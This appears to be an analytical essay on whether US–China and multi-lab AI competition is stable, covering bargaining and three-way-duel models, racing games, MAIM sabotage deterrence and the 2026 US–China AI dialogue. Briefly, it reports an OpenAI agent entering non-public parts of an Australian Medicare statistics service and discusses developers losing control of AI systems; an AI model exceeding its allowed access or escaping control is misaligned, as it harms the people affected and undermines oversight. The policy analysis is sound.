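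Two powers under the same rules are safe only if they are exactly equal. If each has 150 units, neither can win, but if the split is 151 to 149, the larger takes everything, and the smaller has no third power to buy off or ask for help.

The models' results differ from Waltz's conclusions because their assumptions differ. His main objection to larger numbers of powers is that governments misjudge each other's strength, but in these models they never do. He also expects a power that falls behind to build up its own forces, which it can't do if the total is fixed. In the models, a tiny advantage can guarantee victory in a war, whereas nuclear weapons let a much weaker state make victory worthless. The Soviet economy was far smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War, yet the United States did not absorb the Soviet Union.

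In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, two states bargain over resources that also affect who would win a war, and the outcome depends on how much a small advantage in resources improves the odds of victory. In a simplified version that ignores the costs of fighting, suppose one state has 60 percent of the resources and the other has 40. If the stronger state then has a 75 percent chance of victory, the weaker one can expect only 25 percent from a war and will give up resources to avoid it. Each concession worsens its odds and invites another demand, until it has almost nothing left. But if the stronger state has only a 55 percent chance of victory, the weaker one can expect 45 percent from a war, more than it has now, so it can refuse any demand and the two settle into a rough balance.

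Fearon finds that neither path involves war as long as the odds change smoothly with resources. A sudden jump in AI capability could violate that condition.

Gallop (2016) shows that with more than two powers, there may be no bargain that dissuades all of them from fighting. In a simpler example than his model, three powers share 100 units, and any two can seize everything, destroying 10 units in the process. Any pair can get 90 by fighting, so a peaceful division must give every pair at least 90. The three pairs' shares would then have to add up to at least 270, but they add up to only 200, because each power belongs to two pairs. Some pair will therefore always do better by attacking, unless war destroys at least a third of the total or the members of the pair don't trust each other to share.

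These worlds are very abstract. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) compare theirs to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They conclude only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one such world.

### The three-person duel

Another classic model leaves out transfers. Three people with pistols take turns shooting until one is left. Their accuracies are 100, 80 and 50 percent. They draw lots once for the firing order, and anyone may shoot into the ground.

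The two better shots aim at each other, because each would rather face the worst shot in the final duel. The worst shot does best by missing on purpose until one of them is dead. It then fires first in the final duel, and wins with probability 1/2 against the perfect shooter or 5/9 against the 80 percent shooter. If it hit the 80 percent shooter instead, the perfect shooter would certainly kill it. If it hit the perfect shooter, the 80 percent shooter would fire first in the final duel, and the worst shot would survive only one time in nine.

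Half of the time, the perfect shooter fires before the 80 percent shooter and cannot miss. Otherwise the 80 percent shooter gets one chance, and dies after missing. The worst shot's probability of surviving is therefore

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 1/2) ≈ 0.52.

The perfect shooter survives 30 percent of the time and the 80 percent shooter only 18 percent.

Small changes in the rules of a three-way duel matter a lot. Grinshpan's *A three–way duel*, an exercise for probability students, gives the best, middle and worst shots a 24, 31 and 45 percent chance of winning, which is correct if the worst shot always tries to hit somebody. If the players draw lots before every shot, the formulas in Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* give about 29, 35 and 36 percent. The worst shot is still the most likely to win, a pattern that Archetti (2011) calls "survival of the weakest", but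 the lead over the middle shot falls from 14 percentage points to about 1.

Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracies one after another before a duel of this last kind. The first picks 50 percent, the second picks 100 percent, and the third picks slightly below 50 percent and has the best chance of winning. Being a little weaker than the others is an advantage when everybody shoots at the strongest. In AI, looking weak might bring the same advantage, which would give a leading developer or state a reason to hide its best models.

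Real powers differ from the duellists in two ways. They can go decades without fighting, whereas the duellists have no way to make peace. The duellists' accuracy also stays the same, so the weakest can safely wait. If a third AI power waited while the United States and China fought, the winner might become far stronger in the meantime.

### Whether AI power behaves like the units in these models

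Of the resources an AI power holds, chips come closest to being easily transferable. They are easy to count, and one power gains whatever chips another gives up. Data-centre leases show that large amounts of compute can change hands between companies. But moving chips to another country takes months, which gives the power left out of the bargain plenty of time to spoil it with a counter-offer. A power can grant remote access much faster, but it can also cut that access off, so the offer is worth less. Talent is harder still to hand over, because a government can stop its researchers from leaving but can't order them to do good work for somebody else.

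Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* finds, in a model that assumes complete information, that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the things that make them powerful. A rising state can reassure a declining one by accepting a demilitarised zone or abandoning an armament programme. Limits on chips or data centres could serve the same purpose. Knowledge of how to train a better model is much harder to bargain away, because a state cannot prove that it has forgotten something.

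The models also assume that every power can see every other power's share. Safety at exactly half of the total means little if nobody can measure a share to within a few percentage points. If a power's true share is 45 percent and outside estimates may be off by a quarter in either direction, its rivals could estimate anything from 34 to 56 percent, so they can't tell whether it is harmless or about to overwhelm them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

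The powers may disagree about how many of them there are. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore see one opponent where the American companies see several competitors. If so, having more companies at the frontier would not divide its attention.

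Compute is also a poor proxy for power in these models. The United States has about 75 percent of all compute. If that were also its share of power, it could already defeat all other countries together, which it can't.

Rapid, uneven growth is a more serious problem for the coalition models. Suppose the powers with 120, 100 and 80 units grow at the rates in Epoch AI's illustration, fourfold a year for the first and threefold for the others. The first power starts with 40 percent of the total and reaches half when (4/3)^*t* = 1.5, after about 17 months, without taking anything from the others. If the third power has already handed the first power 30 units, the first starts at half and passes it immediately. The transfer then brings no lasting safety unless the others are prepared to hold the leader back, perhaps by sabotage or preventive war.

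Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, differ from chips because the giver keeps a copy. Suppose the third power gives the first a copy of a model worth 60 units. The powers now have 180, 100 and 80 units, and the first has exactly half of the new total of 360. The model has to be worth 60 units, compared with 30 for the chips, because copying also raises the total. The third power keeps all of its 80 units and has 22 percent of the total, compared with 17 percent after handing over chips. The second still has 100 units, but its share falls from 33 to 28 percent.

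Whether sharing a copy of a model benefits both powers depends on its use. A model that designs better medicines can benefit both, but sharing one that finds weaknesses in military networks strengthens a possible enemy. The weakest of three powers will rarely have a model that the strongest wants, so it would probably have to offer chips, energy or money instead.

The assumption of a fixed total may be wrong for a more basic reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) is winner-takes-all. A country could win with a system that does what its developers intend and still suffer catastrophic misuse years later, or gradually hand over so much to AI systems that people lose control.

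### Games with three or more AI developers

Much of the recent theory models only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states. So does *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks for the kind of agreement under which defecting would least improve a state's chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that its main result would hold with more players, but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

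The most detailed exception is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), which models any number of companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing this period earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everyone's stake. In the main case, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all adopt the common research share that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

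The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a published scenario. Gan then sets the strength of the competition so that racing at this speed is the laboratories' best choice. The 69 months are a result, and they imply a very drastic rule. In the model, if each laboratory spends a share *x* of its compute on capability research, the period lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

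Setting *T* to 69 gives an *x* of about 0.06 percent, compared with 50 percent when the laboratories race. The common rule is therefore closer to a halt than to a speed limit, although the laboratories still reach the end eventually because compute keeps doubling every six months.

In this model, if the total danger at a given research share stays the same, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, partly because each takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates. If every new laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may each slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. This is evidence against having many competitors, at least when they are companies racing under a shared risk.

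Copying has the opposite effect. If all the laboratories published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would slow to the coordinated pace. As Gan acknowledges, laboratories actually release findings after a delay and keep some of their research private. The model's assumed racing speed is also hard to justify when progress is very fast. If the period takes less than about 13 months at full speed, the assumed racing speed is not the laboratories' best choice, however strong the competition.

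*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models a milder contest, in which any number of developers invest in skills such as mathematics and coding to beat each other in pairwise comparisons. As in the coalition models, one developer's win is another's loss, but the loser keeps its resources and can try again. Over time, the frontier has become more crowded and use has spread across more developers, while each has kept its own strengths. This pattern fits a lasting oligopoly of companies, but it is little evidence of how they would behave if one could eliminate the others.

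Researchers have also had AI models play such games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two or more simulated companies race for a prize over a hidden number of rounds. A safe move brings 1 unit of progress, while an unsafe one brings 1.5 but raises the company's own risk of a setback. Because that risk is private, adding companies does not let any of them spread the harm from its recklessness over the others, unlike in Gan's model. The AI models tended towards more extreme policies than human players.

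*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests the effect of the number of players more directly. In every round, each model chooses to attack or do nothing, and a single attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing, and peace is better for everybody than mutual attack. Across four models and 80 games of each kind, war broke out in 65 percent of two-player games and 81.3 percent of three-player games.

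Much of the increase may come from having one more player who can start a war, so the result may support Waltz less than it appears to. If players attacked independently, a 65 percent rate with two players would imply about 79 percent with three, even if nobody became more aggressive. The comparison is rough because about half of the two-player wars began with simultaneous attacks, so the choices were probably not independent. The models' private reasoning did shift towards vulnerability and striking first when there were three players. But an attack ended the game for everybody, so two players could never join forces against a third, and the experiment can't show whether they would have restrained the strongest or divided up the weakest.

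## Whether a US–China duopoly would be strategically stable

A rivalry between two powers can be stable in a crisis and still produce a continuing arms race. A duopoly has *crisis stability* if neither side would gain by striking first when tensions are high, and *arms-race stability* if neither would gain by building faster than the other. The United States and Russia have had crisis stability without arms-race stability. Both have nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, so launching one would be suicidal. But Russia worried about American missile defences and developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences could not stop, as Fearon recounts in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

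Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, partly because each would watch the other closely. AI rivals may see less of each other's progress, since a data centre looks much the same from above whether or not its owner has made a breakthrough.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree about who would probably win could both do better by dividing the stakes accordingly. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that nothing can force a rising state to keep a promise not to exploit its future strength. Its rival foresees this and may fight while the odds are still good, even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have offered to go easy on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody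 could have enforced such a deal.

Suppose that everything the two states dispute, now and in all future periods, is worth 1 in total. The declining state has a chance *p*₁ of winning a war today and a smaller chance *p*₂ from the next period on. War costs it *c*, and *d* is the discount factor, the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. Rewritten from the declining state's side, Fearon's condition for a preventive war is

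*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*).

The left side is the value of fighting now, and the right side is the most the declining state can expect from waiting. The rising state can give up everything in dispute for one period, which is worth 1 − *d*. After that, it will offer only *p*₂ − *c*, just enough to prevent a war at the new odds. The table uses *d* = 0.9, *p*₁ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1.

| Later chance of winning (*p*₂) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
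|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.100 | War |
| 0.43 | 0.400 | 0.397 | War, barely |
| 0.45 | 0.400 | 0.415 | Peace |

A sudden fall of seven percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning is therefore enough to cause a war. But a larger fall, from 0.5 to 0.1, does not lead to war if it happens in eight steps of 0.05, one per period, because the rising state can make up for the loss at each step with a concession.

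Powell (2006) states the problem more generally: bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than peace would save. In one version of his model, the declining state makes the offers and both states are very patient. War then occurs if

*Δ*(1 − *k*) > *k*,

where *Δ* is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning and *k* is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys 10 percent, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat is not. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the United States and China are competing for, so on this account neither should start one over AI.

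A smaller shift could justify sabotage than war, because sabotage destroys so little. If an attack destroyed only 1 percent of the stakes, a shift of about one percentage point could be enough. The comparison is loose, since a war in the model settles the dispute permanently and sabotage wouldn't. Still, it suggests that the temptation to attack will be strongest well short of open war.

Crisis stability also depends on how much each side would gain by attacking first. Suppose each would have a 70 percent chance of winning if it attacked first and a 30 percent chance if the other did. If each side's losses from fighting equaled 10 percent of the stakes, each could expect a net 60 percent from attacking first, and no settlement could give both that much. If those losses were 30 percent, each could expect only 40 percent, and an even split would satisfy both. Peace can hold only if the advantage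 of going first, here 40 percent of the stakes, is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Repeated dealings don't help if the loser of the first exchange can't punish anyone later.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. A first-strike advantage more often makes other quarrels harder to settle. Powell shows that it is another case of shifting power, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first.

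*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds the commitment problem unusually severe. States normally keep treaties partly because others would punish them for cheating, but nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. One remedy it proposes is an AI system that refuses to help its own government overpower other countries. That might work if rivals could check that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could train it away.

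### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to feel this temptation and propose using it as a deterrent. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project before it is finished. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert disruption, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

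They also think that governments must work to maintain the standoff. They say governments should tell each other which actions would trigger which responses, build large data centres away from cities, allow some inspection and not fortify their AI projects. The model for this last restraint is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. They want the standoff to last only until the powers can agree on something better.

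Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone. The threat can keep the peace only if a lead in AI is decisive, rivals can see it coming and sabotage it, and the leader believes that they would.

### How decisive a lead would be

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. The first could let one state subdue others without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. The second, a "strategic monopoly", would also neutralize the nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating hidden submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting missiles that survived a first strike. A state that tried to gain such a monopoly but lost control of its AI would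 endanger everyone.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon replies that cancelling the nuclear deterrent would take either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that superintelligence is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would involve thousands of steps that all had to work on the first attempt, against decoys and concealed weapons, with no realistic rehearsal. If there were 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the strike would have only a 37 percent chance of success. A state facing a perfect missile shield could also find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles.

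Great wealth would not be enough either. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state would get far enough ahead. They suggest that capabilities might keep advancing at a manageable pace with China only months behind, and that China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to. A commenter defending MAIM under their article replies that theft would itself be a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

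Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) base their reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. This could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about such an acceleration, and a government can't risk its survival by assuming they are wrong.

This is a stronger reply to Wildeford and Delaney than to Fearon, because although recursive self-improvement might produce an enormous lead in capability, the leader would still have to build and deploy weapons that defeat a nuclear arsenal, without being able to test them together. Fearon allows one exception, AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

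However, a lead that is not decisive can still cause a war if leaders believe it is decisive. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, makes this point in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Burdette and Demelash observe in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might fight either to keep a rival from gaining the advantages of AI or to secure them for itself.

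### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that either country could track the other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but the count misses improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. There are also many laboratories to watch, with at least a dozen at the frontier in America alone, and progress may come in bursts too short for spies to report and governments to respond. Spying can itself be destabilising, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

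American officials could mistake a Chinese cloud-computing programme for a bid for dominance and attack it, or overlook a real bid that relied on a new design. If real bids are rare, false alarms will probably outnumber correct ones. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of making such a bid in a given year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. An alarm would be right only about a third of the time.

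*Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four are that the deterring state can respond, that it is willing to, that the threatened penalty exceeds the gain, and that the state being deterred weighs the two at all.

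One red line Hendrycks has proposed is fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. According to the essay, this line comes too late, and crossing it is too hard to spot. Research becomes automated gradually, so no single step looks like a violation, and any model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and it is hard to threaten a project that is still hidden.

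Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. Deterrence can also work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. Once inspectors have access, the powers could agree on earlier and clearer limits.

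Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good defence of MAIM only if governments would attack on poor information even without it. They have held back at least once, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. Under a doctrine that calls for sabotage, some false alarms that governments would otherwise wait out might lead to conflict.

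### How much sabotage can do

A frontier AI project is vulnerable to sabotage and disruption. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it needs huge data centres, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably slow a project rather than stop it, since developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI-race war games the essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. RAND's first response to MAIM, by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael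 Mazarr, raised a problem of scale. As Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

But a delay may be enough for the follower. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a follower that is seven months behind and needs three months to build a defence loses to a leader that needs five months to prepare an attack. If sabotage sets the leader back five months, the defence is ready in time. If the leader then sets the follower back five months, the original advantage returns. Sabotage therefore helps the follower only if it delays the leader more than the leader's sabotage delays the follower, which may be one reason the mutual sabotage in the war games was indecisive.

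### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would dare to disrupt an American AI project. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to a clear risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous, and a deterrent based on sabotage would work only if they held almost the opposite view.

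The RAND commentators argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 and superintelligence would be worth 10. Trying is worthwhile if sabotage has less than a 90 percent chance of success. If successful sabotage also causes wider damage worth 5, the threshold falls to 60 percent. For similar reasons, the MIRI essay concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten general punishment, which is more dangerous than threatening only the project.

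Hendrycks and Khoja think critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a government that fears sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who did it. They also reject the charge that the threat is aggressive, because they see a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes. They add that deterrence could be useful even against a state determined to race, because small early responses would show that rivals were serious, and protecting the project would divert money and time from research.

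Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, has been compared with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China and the United States both have them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would treat the other. The threat is most believable when the sabotage is small and deniable, but Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that attacks subtle enough to hide may also have limited effects. A US–China duopoly might therefore see a good deal of low-level sabotage without much deterrence.

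### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace held because each side could absorb a first strike and retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM bases stability on a standing threat to strike first. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the two countries formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI worldwide, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI industry and wider society. The protective measures would include dispersing and hiding facilities, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep running while damaged.

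Others at RAND have developed the same idea. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter attacks by making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the competition as a test of endurance as well as speed, and weighs the harm from accidents and misuse against each country's gains. If Jackson is right, being second to reach a new capability need not be a disaster, and a state that believes this has less reason to attack.

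Hendrycks wants AI projects to be exposed, while Mazarr wants them protected. Who is right depends largely on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and slowly enough for rivals to adjust. That resembles the eight-step decline above, which never led to war. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within a few months, a hidden and well-protected project would look like preparation for a takeover, and a promise not to attack wouldn't reassure anyone because the winner could safely break it.

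What a state protects also matters. Making nuclear forces and power grids harder to disable is reassuring on either view, because it reduces what a rival could gain from a lead in AI. Hiding data centres is more doubtful. It makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also creates the uncertainty about a rival's progress that Mazarr's own plan is meant to reduce through openness and intelligence gathering.

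### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The case assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive military power. If Chinese leaders share this assumption, an American race gives them a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the system. And if the race succeeds, a few people will hold power that no court or legislature can check, which threatens the democracy the race was meant to defend.

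Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He writes that if AI could confer godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. For example, each country might get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A RAND newsletter describes a study that finds a prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

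Now suppose that any race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Racing while the other holds back is now worth 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so each country prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing, which is worth 0.7, than by holding back, which is worth nothing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks to models of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

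The argument depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. In this example, they must put the risk above 25 percent. A government that put it at 5 percent would value racing alone at 3.8 and would race even against a rival it trusted. The Manhattan Trap gives a good reason to avoid racing to anyone who believes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that developers might well lose control of it. American advocates of racing tend to accept the first claim but play down the second.

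Preventive war is also less certain than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its work and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

### Stability in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the duopoly looks much more stable in a crisis than in an arms race. Nuclear weapons are the main reason, since no plausible lead in AI is worth a nuclear war and neither side can yet disarm the other. According to reports summarised by Mazarr, Chinese experts don't appear to think China is approaching a point of decisive disadvantage. They seem to expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. As long as they hold this view, the fear that drives preventive war is mostly missing.

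China's average lag of about seven months behind the United States also helps stability. A follower that close can hope to catch up without violence, and the leader can't be confident that it will have time to turn its advantage into usable weapons. A short lag helps arms-race stability less, because in a close race both sides can see what a little more speed might gain them.

Fast gains weaken both kinds of stability. At the recent pace, a lag of seven months corresponds to about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI research by AI systems made progress four times as fast, the same lag would correspond to about 33 points, more than the 20 that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. China's relative decline would resemble the single large drop in Fearon's model more than the eight small steps, even though its lag in months had not changed. Other nuclear powers might react more violently.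 Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

Sarah Kreps argues, in her volume with colleagues, that faster AI progress might help stability, because the most dangerous time is the long and uncertain approach to AGI, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities. Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of training runs, but the strongest American models are now internal, and outsiders cannot test them.

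These hidden models are probably the most worrying feature of the present situation. American officials can download the best Chinese open-weight models and test them, but their Chinese counterparts have to rely on spies or guess. The United States could reassure China by revealing what its best systems can do, but it might lose an advantage. Japan was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff thought the chance of victory was about even, while Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct them, because they wouldn't have believed mere claims and a convincing explanation would have given away its plans. A country with an AI system that can break into a rival's military networks has the same problem, because the rival could start repairing the weaknesses as soon as it saw a demonstration.

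## Proposals for the United States and China to govern advanced AI jointly

A *condominium* is joint rule by two powers over a matter that also affects others, historically usually a territory. Britain and France jointly ruled the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, from 1906 to 1980, with two police forces and two sets of laws, and the islanders were citizens of neither country. In an AI condominium, the United States and China would jointly set rules for the most capable systems, including rules that bind people in other countries.

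The United States and China do not yet govern advanced AI jointly, though they have begun to talk. The table lists five proposed arrangements, roughly in order of how much control over its own AI each government would give up.

| Arrangement | What the two agree | How each checks | After a breach | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | To warn each other of serious AI incidents | No checks | Nothing specified | Perhaps fewer crises |
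| Shared safety research | To exchange test methods and results | By repeating the tests | The other side stops sharing | Whatever the two publish |
| Limits on training | To ban large training runs | Chip tracking, inspections, spying | Sanctions, then disruption | Access to permitted AI, or export controls if they stay out |
| Rules built into chips | To use chips that enforce shared rules | By inspecting the chips | The chips block the run | Possibly a vote on large runs |
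| Joint laboratory | To build the best models together | Staff from both countries work there | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

The order is debatable. A strict limit on training would stop much of the AI development that a joint laboratory is meant to speed up. But each country would keep its own laboratories under a limit, while a joint laboratory would put the best work of both under shared management.

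### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that month, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

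The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

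President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But in a dispute, an official who took the American term literally could argue that the channel covers only systems that far surpass people. That would exclude cases like the OpenAI agent that entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026.

Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has announced who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria,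 one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A near miss earlier in the year illustrates the uses and limits of such a channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese column that retells a CNN story, describes an American special-operations analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded the ship was carrying nuclear-weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. Neither government has linked the channel to this case, although CNN published its story two days before the September talks.

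The new channel might not have helped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, describes it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but the Americans didn't know until the last moment that their model had made a mistake. An ordinary military hotline, over which one side could ask the other about a ship, might have been more useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

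Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what the minimum was. The Chinese state-media account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military pledge.

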